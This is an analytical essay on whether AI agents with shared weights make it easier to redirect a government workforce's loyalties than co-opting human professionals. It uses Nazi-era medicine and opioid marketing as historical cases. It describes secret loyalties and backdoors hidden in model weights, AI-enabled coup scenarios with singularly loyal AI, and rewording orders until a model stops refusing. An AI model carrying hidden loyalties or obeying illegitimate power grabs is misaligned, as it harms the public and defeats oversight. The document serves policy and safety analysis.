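# Changing the loyalties of an AI workforce with one update, compared with co-opting a human profession

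## How people and AI models come to serve someone

Governments and firms have begun to give work to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Thousands or even millions of copies of one model may run at once, all with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Whoever can change the model can therefore change how a whole workforce behaves, and perhaps whom it serves. Co-opting doctors, judges, teachers or officials means getting them to serve a ruler or company instead of patients, pupils or the public, and it has required dealing with a great many separate people. Writers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some think the need for many willing people protects the public. Others reply that professions gave way too easily to protect anyone, that one well-designed model could refuse unlawful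 orders everywhere, or that elected leaders should be able to redirect the state quickly.

A minister who wants 10,000 benefits officers to favour one group of claimants can send them a circular, but some will ask for the legal basis, some will apply it loosely, and one may well give it to a newspaper. Somebody also has to go through the files to find out who is complying. If copies of one AI model decide the claims instead, an administrator can add a sentence to the model's standing instructions. Unless the developer trained the model to refuse, it will apply the new rule to every claim that arrives from then on, without the minister having to persuade anyone.

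Schneier and Sanders (2025) wrote in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, an essay on the cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk led for Donald Trump, that "a single prompt change" could make automated welfare programmes favour one group and disadvantage another. To get the same result from a human bureaucracy, a leader might have to fire and replace tens of thousands of people.

### Professions, principals and loyalty

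A profession is an occupation whose members train, qualify or take an oath under standards that their employer did not write. A hospital can dismiss a surgeon, but it does not issue the surgeon's licence and cannot rewrite the surgeon's code of ethics. *Dual-Loyalty*, an article on corporate ownership in the health professions, lists codes of ethics, standards of practice and complaints systems as the tools of licensing bodies. Benefit officers are a borderline case because they seldom hold a licence, though civil-service law can serve some of the same purposes.

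A principal is the person or body on whose behalf a professional or an AI agent acts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, applies the word to those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests merely count, such as a third party to a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* lists the principals as Anthropic, the operators who build products on its platform, and the users of those products. Under this scheme, a benefit claimant who types questions into the ministry's system is a user, and so a junior principal. A claimant whose file the system processes overnight is only someone whose interests count. When it designs the system, the ministry settles which of the two a claimant will be, probably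 without thinking of this as a choice about loyalty.

Loyalty here means a lasting tendency to favour one principal's wishes or interests when they conflict with those of others. The word implies no feeling, so it can apply to both an official and a set of model weights. Because the tendency must last, an officer who bends one decision under threat has not changed loyalties, and neither has a model that follows one odd request.

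Many professionals have duties to more than one party. *Dual Loyalty & Human Rights In Health Professional Practice* (Physicians for Human Rights, 2002) gave the standard definition of dual loyalty in medicine, a conflict between a clinician's professional duties to a patient and obligations, "express or implied, real or perceived", to a third party such as an employer, an insurer or the state. Prison doctors are the obvious example, and *A Narrative Review of Dual Loyalty Conflicts in Custodial Settings* (2025) covers the same conflict in military detention, immigration facilities and inpatient psychiatric units. Benefit officers face a similar conflict because they owe claimants a fair decision under the statute and owe the ministry obedience.

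AI agents are designed to serve several parties, and their makers handle conflicts by ranking those parties. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of "developers" (customers who build on its models), then those of users. Within the limits that OpenAI sets, the customer who built the application therefore outranks the person talking to it. The World Medical Association's pledge, by contrast, makes the patient's health the doctor's first consideration. OpenAI's ranking may be sensible for a shop's help desk, but in a benefits office it means that, by default, the ministry's instructions take priority over the claimant's.

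### Pressing people, replacing them, going around them

A leader who wants a body of people to change sides can pressure its members, replace them, or bypass them. Lotta, in *Bureaucracy and democracy*, found all three in Brazil under President Jair Bolsonaro. Officials came under pressure as the government brought more lawsuits against them and revised dismissal procedures, and as eight public organisations barred staff from giving interviews or publishing articles. The government also put loyalists into positions of influence, and members of the military were due to hold about 6,000 political posts, or 30 percent of the total, in 2022. It bypassed the officials who stayed by shutting them out of committees and information systems and ignoring their technical advice. Mexico's government bypassed its regular offices on a larger scale when it hired more than 19,000 former party members and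 sympathisers, the "Servants of the Nation", to do street-level work.

Software can also bypass officials, and this is the closest precedent for the model in the ministry. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened at the Dutch agency that awarded student grants. Its officers once had enormous leeway and sometimes used it badly. They could award a young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for university without help. The agency introduced computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s the officers mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed, and after a new law in 1986 the software decided each application and printed the letter. A person looked at the case only if the student objected.

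The officers' discretion passed to the system designers, lawyers and IT staff who turned the statute into code, without anyone having to win the officers over. The choices these people made then applied to every student in the country. Bovens and Zouridis mention that the designers built a particular reading of the travel expense rules into the algorithm. An administrative court refused to accept that reading, and because the same error applied to everyone, the court had only one reading to strike down.

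*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 a computer was making 77 percent of decisions in the Dutch child-benefit scheme, which had just under two million claimants. Civil servants kept the cases that raised a suspicion of fraud or involved more than one country. In legally complicated fields, staff could also steer a result through the way they entered the information, but an AI agent that read the documents directly would mostly remove this small freedom. Both Dutch studies limit their claims to high-volume agencies, where the law already has an if/then form that programmers can copy. Language models depend less on such rules because they can work from a paragraph of general guidance, so they could bring teaching, social work and parts of medicine under a kind of central control that earlier software could not manage.

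### The layers of a model

The developer is the company that makes the model, and the operator is whoever runs it for a purpose, such as the ministry. An update is any change by either of them that changes how deployed copies behave. Updates can happen in several places, and they differ a good deal in who can make them and who would notice.

The outermost layer is the surrounding software, which fetches documents for the model, gives it tools, filters its answers and keeps the logs. A ministry could disadvantage a group by changing only this software, for instance so that it no longer passes the group's medical letters to the model. The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's request. Lawfare notes that developers can change these prompts quickly, and that Anthropic publishes its own while other companies keep theirs private. OpenAI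 acknowledges in its 2025 Spec that customers may not know about the system messages it inserts, and that users may not see either those messages or the customer's instructions.

In further training, often called fine-tuning, the developer adjusts an existing model's weights using new examples. The change is then stored in the weights, where nobody can read it as they could a written instruction. Full retraining starts from the beginning and produces a new model, which may differ from the old one in any respect.

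The model specification, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is the developer's written account of how the model should behave. Developers use it in training, but editing the text does not change the copies already running. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", usually written to be up to three months ahead of the models. Training can lag behind the text, teach something that contradicts it, or produce the right answers in tests for reasons that fail elsewhere. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) pointed out that the company still described its production models as not fully reflecting the text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates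 Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. A large rewrite of the text can therefore leave the model's allegiances mostly unchanged. More worryingly, a developer could retrain a model to have different allegiances and leave the published document as it was.

The times below are rough and will vary between companies.

| Layer | Who can usually change it | How fast | Which copies it reaches |
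|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | The operator, or the developer in its own products | Minutes to days | Those running inside that software |
| System prompt | The developer in its own products; the customer in its own application | Minutes | All new sessions in that product or application |
| Further training | The developer; sometimes a customer, for its own version | Days to weeks | Those that switch to the new weights |
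| Model specification | The developer | A day for the text, weeks or months for behaviour | None directly; later models through training |
| Full retraining | The developer | Months | Those that move to the new model |

The people who can act at these layers do not have equal power. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's account that OpenAI writes the Spec and trains models to respect its boundaries, customers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. A ministry that edits its own prompt is still working within limits set by someone else. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the Spec, concluded that whoever controls the top level can change the other rules.

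### How far one change reaches

In practice no single edit reaches every AI agent in a country, partly because competing developers supply them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* recounts that the US government signed agreements covering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and that the Pentagon signed with four AI companies that year for up to $200 million each. Using several developers is decent protection against one rogue company, since a change to Claude leaves Gemini as it was. It is weaker protection against a government because, as the same commentary argues, all these firms depend on the executive for contracts and export licences and may learn to anticipate its preferences without being ordered to. It also does not protect claimants whose ministry bought only one model.

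Customers add their own instructions, so copies with identical weights can behave quite differently in a bank and in a tax office. Different versions are also in use at the same time. Askell and colleagues say that their constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A customer may also have version pinning, the right to stay on a tested version until it chooses to move. Pinning gives the customer time to test the next version, but the surrounding software and any instructions that the developer inserts can still change.

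Open weights set the firmest limit on the developer's control. Once a customer has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines, the developer cannot alter them remotely, though the customer still can. A ministry that hosts its own open model is therefore protected if the vendor's aims change, but claimants are, if anything, more exposed to a change in the ministry's aims, because no outside company's rules now override the ministry's instructions.

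### Lawful changes, unlawful orders and hidden loyalties

"Favour one group" could describe good government. Suppose parliament votes higher payments for families with disabled children, the ministry announces the change, and the model applies it from Monday. The change is open and lawful, and its speed is mostly good because the families get their money sooner. Schneier and Sanders, though alarmed, grant that AI could let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes swiftly.

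The minister might instead openly order the system to reject claims from one ethnic group, although the statute forbids this. Anyone who can read the instructions can see what they require, so the question is whether the agent complies. A law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means, even when they come from its own principal. OpenAI already includes avoiding violations of law among the purposes of its highest-ranking rules. The opposite design is singular loyalty, in which the AI openly obeys one leader or small group above the law or the institution.

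When a change of loyalty is hidden, there may be no visible order to refuse. A secret loyalty is a tendency to advance one actor's interests, created deliberately and hidden from users, operators or auditors. *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes it from two cruder kinds of tampering: a general political slant, which ordinary testing should detect fairly easily, and a backdoor, which stays dormant until a trigger phrase appears. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work for its hidden beneficiary whenever it had the chance, without needing a trigger. IAPS considered backdoors already feasible. It thought that models at the time of writing lacked the situational awareness and agency for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but that they might acquire both in the near future.

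A model with a secret loyalty in the benefits office might handle claims correctly but occasionally misfile a complaint that would embarrass the minister. How hard the loyalty is to detect depends on where it was introduced. If it comes from an unpublished line in the system prompt, claimants cannot see it, but any auditor with access to the file can. If somebody trained it into the weights, the ministry's staff could read every instruction the model receives and find nothing wrong.

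## The view that needing many willing people protects the public

A minister who wanted to turn 10,000 human officers against the claimants they serve would need most of them to cooperate. People who hold the first of the four views see that need as a safeguard, although nobody designed it as one. A leader who depends on many people has to keep them willing, or at least quiet, and AI agents could remove that constraint.

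Schneier and Sanders write that a presidential order often has no real effect until public servants change what they do. There are many public servants, and the career officials among them usually outlast the president, which makes sudden change harder. Written law also leaves gaps that require judgment. In a human bureaucracy, thousands of people fill those gaps, each a little differently, and a president will struggle to push all their decisions in the same direction.

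With AI agents in those jobs, a few people at the top would exercise that judgment for everyone. Schneier and Sanders imagine an executive who redirects immigration enforcement with one instruction, or directs a regulator towards or away from a particular company on a whim. Congress would lose influence too, since a president who commanded the agents directly could more easily apply a statute against its purpose. They suggest that the 2025 purge of civil servants may be the last time a president has to replace people to change what the government does. They still favour introducing AI gradually, under public oversight, to help public servants with their work.

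### Rulers and their helpers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers depend on the people they rule. He found it surprising how easily a few people govern so many. Force is always on the side of the governed, he wrote, so governors have only opinion to support them. He meant the belief that a government is useful to the people who live under it, and beliefs about who has a right to power and to property. Hume thought that fear and the hope of reward could strengthen a ruler's hold but not create it. A tyrant is a single man whose "bodily force can reach but a small way", so people fear him only because they expect others to act for him.

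Hume thought a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". This makes it harder to use Hume to argue that the public is protected, because well-paid guards may be willing to do dreadful things to everyone else. The need for willing helpers protects the public only as far as the helpers share some of the public's objections. Professional training is supposed to supply those objections.

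The American political scientist Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, built a theory of resistance on a similar observation. He listed six sources of a ruler's power:

- authority, meaning people's acceptance that the ruler may command
- the number of people who obey and help
- their skills and knowledge
- habits and beliefs that favour obedience
- material resources, such as money and transport
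- sanctions, the punishments available to the ruler

Sharp argued that all six depend on cooperation that people can withdraw. The more extensive and detailed a ruler's control, the more help it takes. Even punishment requires people to make arrests, and police who lose faith in the government may become lax or mutiny.

Sharp wrote that refusal can bring down a government only if it is widespread and continues after the punishments begin. People without independent organisations are usually incapable of this, and the ruler can deal with them "one by one". He therefore cared a great deal about churches, unions, local governments and other bodies that can act without the ruler's permission, which he called loci of power. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, an essay on his work, explains that they check a ruler best when they are numerous and widely spread. In excerpts from *Social Power and Political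 Freedom* (2016), Sharp concedes that anyone who wants to control rulers by withdrawing support faces "immense practical problems".

The political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote in her essay *On Violence* that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by removing "the human factor completely" and letting one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013) opens with this passage.

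Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes much the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocracies today need humans to carry out their orders, and humans often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. An autocracy that ran on AI would not have those limits. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He has the same worry about democracies, whose safeguards against turning the army on the public also assume that such operations take many people. He lists AI companies among the possible abusers of this power.

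In Sharp's terms, a loyal AI workforce would replace the ruler's helpers, their skills and, if it controlled weapons, the people who punish. It would not automatically supply authority or belief. It would also need chips, electricity and, at least until machines did that work, people to run the data centres. The ruler would still depend on other people, but on far fewer, and most would be technicians who never deal with benefit claims or protesters.

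### What reluctant people do

If the minister orders the benefits office to reject every claim from one ethnic group, open refusal is only one possible response, and perhaps not the most common. Officers can also question the order, leak it, or delay it for a month by sending each file to the lawyers or insisting that the form needs a second signature. An experienced manager may resign, in which case the office loses her knowledge and her colleagues learn that something is wrong. A union official may warn the other branches before the order reaches them.

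*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, treats employees as an important check on heads of state, because employees can use discretion in carrying out orders and can refuse or expose orders they think illegitimate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about losing this check in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

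A minister whose plan needs 200 people also has to tell each of them something about it, and each then knows enough to cause trouble. Secrecy can fail even if nobody objects on principle, because people gossip and keep copies. Forethought gives the example of a private army, which today takes many people a long time to build. Somebody would notice and stop it well before it could challenge a national military.

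A leader who needs willing people must also give them reasons. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson points out that leaders who want to remove the checks on their power have to find ideologies and justifications that their supporters can rally behind, so they can seldom grab power brazenly. Some of the protection may therefore come before anyone refuses, when a leader scales back or drops a plan that the staff would not accept. Historians would find this harder to count than refusals, because orders that were never given leave little trace in the archives.

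An administrator who edits a system prompt does not need such a story. If a copy of the model refuses, the refusal normally goes back to whoever gave the instruction, and that person can reword it and try again. Unlike a person, the copy cannot go home and tell its family, and it cannot warn anybody else unless someone has given it a way to contact an inspector or a court.

### Singular loyalty

Forethought names three ways AI could make a coup easier: exclusive access to the most powerful systems for a few people, secret loyalty, and singular loyalty. Singular loyalty bears most directly on the need for willing people, because it would let a leader do without staff whose allegiance has to be won and kept. Forethought had in mind AI that surpasses leading human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and weapons development, and stressed that the systems of April 2025 fell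 far short of this. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thought that something comparable was likely if progress continued at the same rate for another year or two.

They do not expect AI to obey blindly by default. They think there will be pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms, particularly in the army and the government. Their three scenarios describe how that pressure could fail.

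In the first, a leading AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want the system to have ethical limits, but management persuades people that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore do things that are unethical but legal, which could include building secret loyalties into the company's next models.

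The second scenario takes place during rising tension with a rival country. Military officials buy robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but do not specify which takes priority, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. Davidson told AXRP that he could not be confident that a line-by-line reading of the US Constitution would rule out such an army, though he thought the Constitution was clearly intended to limit the president's control over the military.

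In the third scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they prioritize presidential directives, with only minimal legal checks. The press protests and officials resign, but the president goes ahead, and the courts, under pressure, allow it.

Nobody in these stories hacks anything. In the first and third, people object and lose, and after that nobody asks them again. This seems to me the most worrying feature of the

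 scenarios. Human officials get a fresh chance to resist with every new order, whereas the officials who resign in the third story use up theirs on the day the software arrives.

Forethought gives several reasons to take the scenarios seriously. Leaders want loyal systems for everyday purposes, whether or not they plan to seize power, and they already have the authority to push for them. Correct behaviour is also hard to specify, because presidents and generals have legitimate authority and it is unclear what an AI system should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal. In a war or a pandemic, governments may deploy systems before anyone has settled these questions.

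After a successful coup, the new ruler could eventually use loyal machines to replace the supporters who had helped, including guards and close allies. Hume's emperor, by contrast, had to keep his guards content for as long as he reigned.

### Two hundred officials and one model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unlawful order succeeds only if 200 officials all comply, and that each independently has a 3 percent chance of refusing. These officials are fairly docile, but the chance that none of them refuses is only 0.97^200, or about 0.2 percent. Now suppose that copies of one model fill all 200 posts, and that there is a 3 percent chance its training has disposed it to refuse this order. Either every copy refuses or none does, so the order has a 97 percent chance of going through.

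The average number of refusals is six in both cases. The number will usually be between two and eleven among the officials, but with the model it is either zero or 200, and almost always zero. Having many people makes at least one refusal nearly certain only if each person decides independently.

Shared fear can stop the officials from deciding independently. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that it keeps all of them from refusing, and that otherwise they decide independently as before. The chance that nobody refuses then rises from 0.2 percent to about 40 percent. Hiring more officials would not help, because the chance would still be 40 percent with 2,000 of them. On these figures, the officials are still a much better safeguard than the model, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared fear.

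People can all stay silent even when most of them dislike the leader. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as attempts to make every soldier expect the coup to succeed. Nobody wants a bloodbath or to be on the losing side, so the plotters capture a radio station and announce that they have already won, or they call the senior commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed. If no one objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. Hume allowed for this when he wrote that a tyrant's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others".

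Sharp's unions and churches matter here because they let people find out what their colleagues really think. The independence that protects the public is independence from the ruler, so it is compatible with Sharp's hope that people would refuse together. Officials who can talk to one another without the minister hearing are harder to fool with a false show of unanimity and harder to target one by one.

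The calculation also overstates the protection the officials provide, because it assumes that a single refusal stops the plan. Many plans need far fewer people. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If the order needs only ten officials, there is a 74 percent chance that all ten comply. Other plans need many people but can succeed despite some refusals. If the minister can tolerate up to ten refusals among the 200 officials, the order succeeds about 96 percent of the time, almost as often as with the model.

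| Who must carry out the order | Chance that it succeeds |
|---|---|
| 200 officials deciding independently, all needed | 0.2% |
| The same, with a 40% chance that fear silences everyone | 40% |
| 10 officials deciding independently, all needed | 74% |
| 4 independent models with 50 posts each, all needed | 89% |
| 200 officials deciding independently, up to 10 refusals tolerated | 96% |
| One model in all 200 posts | 97% |

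The minister's plan for the benefits office is closer to the kind that tolerates some refusals. If six officers go on approving claims that the minister wants rejected, the other 194 still reject theirs. Sharp thought that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to several things, including the number who disobey. By that measure, the officials and the model each prevent 3 percent of the plan on average. The officials protect claimants better only if a refusal prevents more than the officer's own share of the rejections, for instance because the officer also tells a judge.

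A minister who sacks everyone who refuses and asks someone else from the same pool will fill all 200 posts after asking about 206 people. The refusals by themselves lead only to about six dismissals and some delay. But 206 people now know about the order, and if each has a 1 percent chance of telling a journalist, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one does. However, dismissals also frighten those who stay. Davidson describes a president who fires and jails whoever refuses as a show of strength, which would make it more likely that everyone stays silent. If an AI model refuses, the ministry can ask for a different version or buy from a competitor, and only a few people need to know why.

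Some copies may refuse an order while others comply, because they read different files and work under different instructions in different offices. A sentence in one claimant's letter may prompt a refusal that never occurs elsewhere. If the copies refused independently, at 3 percent each, their refusals would protect the public as well as the officials' refusals do. Real copies probably fall somewhere between refusing independently and all responding the same way, and closer to responding the same way when they all receive the same order, because they share the same weights. The minister's staff can also try different wordings on one copy until one works and then send that wording to all the rest. Officials are harder to test this way because they remember earlier attempts.

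A model's chance of refusing also need not be 3 percent, as it is for the officials. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, quotes the passage in which Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. Amodei still thinks trained humans are more likely than a drone army to object to unlawful orders. But a model with a 60 percent chance of refusing would protect the public as well as the 200 officials who might be frightened into silence. If fear silenced them more often than assumed, a less reliable model could match them.

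## The view that professions were too easily taken over to protect anyone

How well 200 officials protect the public depends on how often people refuse to go along, and sceptics think history shows that they often don't. Doctors, teachers and officials have sometimes switched their loyalty to a new government within months. Some were afraid, but many liked the government or wanted the jobs it offered. If that is normal, replacing a ministry's officers with copies of one model removes much less protection than Schneier and Sanders suppose.

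The sceptics' main case is German medicine under the Nazis. German doctors had most of what should make a profession hard to co-opt, including long training, established associations and an international reputation. *The Medical Professional Elimination Program and the Ideology and Motivation* (Weisz and Hemstreet, 2024) adds that the doctors held the Hippocratic oath in very high regard.

### German doctors after January 1933

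Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 7 April his government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which barred Jews and political opponents from state posts, including those in public health and at universities. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) reports that universities dismissed nearly a fifth of their academics, four-fifths of them because of Jewish descent and the rest as political opponents. Measures of 22 April and 2 June stopped health insurers from paying Jewish and dissident doctors in private practice. Some veterans of the First World War were exempt until 1935, so the early measures fell hardest on women and younger men.

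The government also took over the professional associations, in a process it called *Gleichschaltung*, or bringing into line. Hitler or his representatives could choose who filled any important post, and they appointed medical deans, professors and the heads of associations. They did not have to win over an association's members one by one if they could choose its chairman.

Many of those members had something to gain. In January 1933 Germany had more doctors than work for them, and promotion was slow and badly paid. By early 1934, according to Weisz and Hemstreet, 2,600 Jewish doctors had lost their positions and "Aryan" doctors had quickly filled them. The census of June 1933 counted 51,527 physicians, so the vacancies equalled about 5 percent of the profession. Salaries rose for those who remained. In 1935 the Reich Physicians' Ordinance gave doctors the higher status and stronger organisation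 they had long wanted, while barring new Jewish doctors. Czech and colleagues find no significant opposition to these measures from non-Jewish doctors, and Nazi physicians often planned the persecution themselves.

Estimates of how many doctors joined the Nazi party vary. In *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology in Germany*, Schneider, Wolters and Seifert (2025) take a figure of about 49 percent from the historian Michael Kater, whose work is the usual starting point, but note that newer studies give higher figures. Weisz and Hemstreet give 45 percent. Czech and colleagues give 50 to 65 percent by 1945, a much larger share than in any other academic profession.

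Weisz and Hemstreet compare their 45 percent of doctors with 1 percent of the general population, a figure that must be far too low. Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026), in *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, digitised the party's surviving membership cards and put the total at roughly 11 million people by 1945, or about one in six adults. Doctors therefore joined at around three or four times the average rate. Part of that gap is probably because most doctors were middle-class men, a group the party recruited heavily.

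It also matters when they joined. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* (2012) states that more than half of all physicians joined early, during the Weimar Republic. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of about 6 percent of the profession who belonged to the Nazi physicians' league before Hitler took power. Nationally, Bosshart and colleagues found that membership surged only after the election of 5 March 1933, when it was fairly clear who had won. On 1 May the party stopped accepting new applicants, ostensibly to keep out opportunists. Schneider and colleagues identified 30 party members among the heads of university pharmacology institutes. Two had joined before 1933, eleven joined that year, and 17 joined between 1937 and 1941.

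Late joining arguably supports the sceptics more than early fanaticism would, because a profession that waits to see who wins and then joins the winner could be co-opted by almost any government, whereas one full of convinced Nazis would be an unusual case.

People in the same occupation also seem to have followed one another into the party. Bosshart and colleagues found that where a town had early party members in an occupation, later members there tended to come from the same occupation. The surge of March 1933 was stronger in places where the existing members included doctors, policemen and especially teachers. Membership cards cannot show who persuaded whom, but one would expect this pattern if colleagues watched each other before deciding. That is very different from the independent refusals that made 200 officials look so safe.

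### What happened when some doctors refused

The sterilisation law of July 1933 is an unusually clear test of this view, because refusing was easy. The law required doctors to report patients with any of a list of supposedly hereditary conditions, including "congenital feeblemindedness", which could be interpreted very broadly. Public health officers and the directors of psychiatric hospitals usually complied. Many doctors in private practice did not report their patients, and Czech and colleagues know of no documented case in which a doctor suffered for failing to report.

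The programme went ahead without them. Other doctors made the reports, sat as judges on the new "hereditary health courts" and performed the operations, and by 1945 they had sterilised at least 310,000 people. A family doctor who stayed silent may have saved some of her patients, but a patient who later entered a hospital or came to the attention of a public health office could still come before a court. When the regime began killing people with disabilities and mental illnesses during the war, few health professionals openly refused to take part, although the state rarely punished those who refused.

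The regime also changed what doctors learned about their duties. It made "race hygiene" compulsory in medical schools and opened a training centre at Alt Rehse to turn doctors' attention from individual patients to the health of the *Volk*, the German people as the Nazis defined it. In 1939 it added a mandatory course that included medical ethics, which made Germany one of the first countries to require the subject. Rudolf Ramm's textbook for the course put the good of the *Volk* above everything else.

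A profession's code is therefore safe from employers only while the government leaves it alone. But the Nazis took six years to rewrite the code, and the course that taught the new version reached only students. Older doctors had learned a different code and had to forget it, ignore it or be hypocrites. A developer that retrains a model can change the whole AI workforce with one update, without waiting for an older generation to retire.

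### A board meeting in October 1933

The minutes of the German Pharmacological Society show how the ministry put pressure on it. The society had about 260 members in the early 1930s, of whom 47, or 18 percent, were Jewish. When its board met on 1 October 1933, Wolfgang Heubner told the meeting that the ministry insisted on a change of board and would dissolve the society if it refused.

*The German Pharmacological Society during the Nazi regime (1933–1945) and its resurrection* (Goebels, Wolters and Seifert, 2025) reproduces minutes of what followed, as quoted in 1995 by the society's historian Erich Muscholl. Otto Riesser observed that most of those present thought the resignation of the "non-Aryan" board members unavoidable. He then proposed wording which stated that, in "the present circumstances", the society could not form a board under its existing statutes and therefore handed the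 leadership to Heubner until it had new statutes. The meeting adopted this unanimously.

The resolution removed three members, including Riesser himself and Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize three years later. It did not mention Jews, and nobody had to vote to expel a colleague. Those present could tell themselves that they were saving the society, and it did survive as an organization. Heubner found a second board member when a court required one, and the society met again in September 1934. He noted in his diary that the 30 to 40 people who came were all non-Jewish Germans. New statutes, of a kind the state imposed on all associations, let the interior minister dismiss the board or suspend its decisions at any time.

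The society resisted a little. In 1935 its board rejected a proposal to remove members who had stopped paying dues and whose post came back undelivered, which could only have meant the emigrants. Most of the persecuted members were still listed in 1938, but by then they had lost their laboratories and many had left the country, so being listed helped them very little.

Otto Krayer did more by refusing the chair of pharmacology in Düsseldorf, which the state offered him after expelling its Jewish holder, Philipp Ellinger. Krayer emigrated, first to England and then to the United States. The government could do without him because it could appoint Otto Girndt instead. Schneider and colleagues report that Girndt, who had joined the party in 1933, became professor in 1934 against the wishes of the local faculty, and that his institute later researched nerve gas for the army. Of the 27 institute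 directors who took office between 1933 and 1945, 22 were party members.

The takeover was faster in Vienna. When Germany annexed Austria on 13 March 1938, the city's College of Physicians had 890 members, 541 of them Jewish under Nazi law. Hlade, Volc-Platzer and colleagues (2026), in *The College of Physicians in Vienna and its Jewish members*, found that the Jewish board members resigned within days. On 18 March Adolf Irtl, who soon became the College's provisional head, asked the Berlin Medical Society in a letter how it had dealt with its own Jewish members. Irtl kept collecting subscriptions from the people he meant to exclude, and about 350 of them paid. The state dissolved the College in October, and the body that replaced it in February 1939 admitted no Jews. The College did not survive even though 60 percent of its members were targets, partly because the state could abolish it.

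### Opioid makers and their prescribers

Companies have no police, but they can influence professionals with money, and quite small amounts have been enough. Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in the United States in 1996. The physician Art Van Zee described its marketing in a 2009 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Purdue expanded its sales force from 318 representatives in 1996 to 671 in 2000 and used prescription data to find the doctors most worth visiting. It invited more than 5,000 doctors, pharmacists and nurses to all-expenses-paid conferences at resorts. In 2001, it paid its representatives $40 million in bonuses.

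Other opioid makers did similar things. Using the federal register of drug-company payments, Scott Hadland and colleagues counted about 375,000 opioid-related payments, worth $46 million, to 68,000 US doctors between August 2013 and December 2015. About one US doctor in twelve received a payment. A few hundred people took most of the money, largely in speaking fees, while the typical payment was a meal worth about $15. In a later study, the same group found that doctors who received any such payment in 2014 wrote about 9 percent more opioid prescriptions for Medicare patients the next year than doctors who received none. The payments probably did not cause all of the difference, because companies call on doctors who already prescribe a lot.

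Few of these doctors would have agreed that they had changed sides, because they still believed they were treating pain and a free meal did not feel like a bribe. Co-option of this kind is hard to refuse because nobody ever asks for anything disgraceful. It was also slow and incomplete. The companies had to find, visit and feed doctors individually, year after year, and in the period that Hadland and colleagues studied, eleven in twelve doctors took nothing recorded in the register.

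### One alert in the medical records

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, offered a drug maker a cheaper route. Tens of thousands of US doctors' offices used its electronic medical records software, which could show a doctor an alert during a consultation. Such alerts are supposed to reflect accepted medical standards, for instance by warning that two drugs interact.

On 27 January 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The company admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from an opioid maker. In return for nearly $1 million, it built an alert meant to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, and the opioid maker's marketing staff helped design it. The department did not name the opioid maker at the time, but in November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to federal charges that included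 paying Practice Fusion.

The sponsor paid $1 million for the alert. The $145 million consists of a criminal fine of about $25.4 million, a forfeiture of just under $1 million and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered false claims about what the software could do and more than a dozen arrangements with drug companies, so the $145 million was not a penalty for the alert alone.

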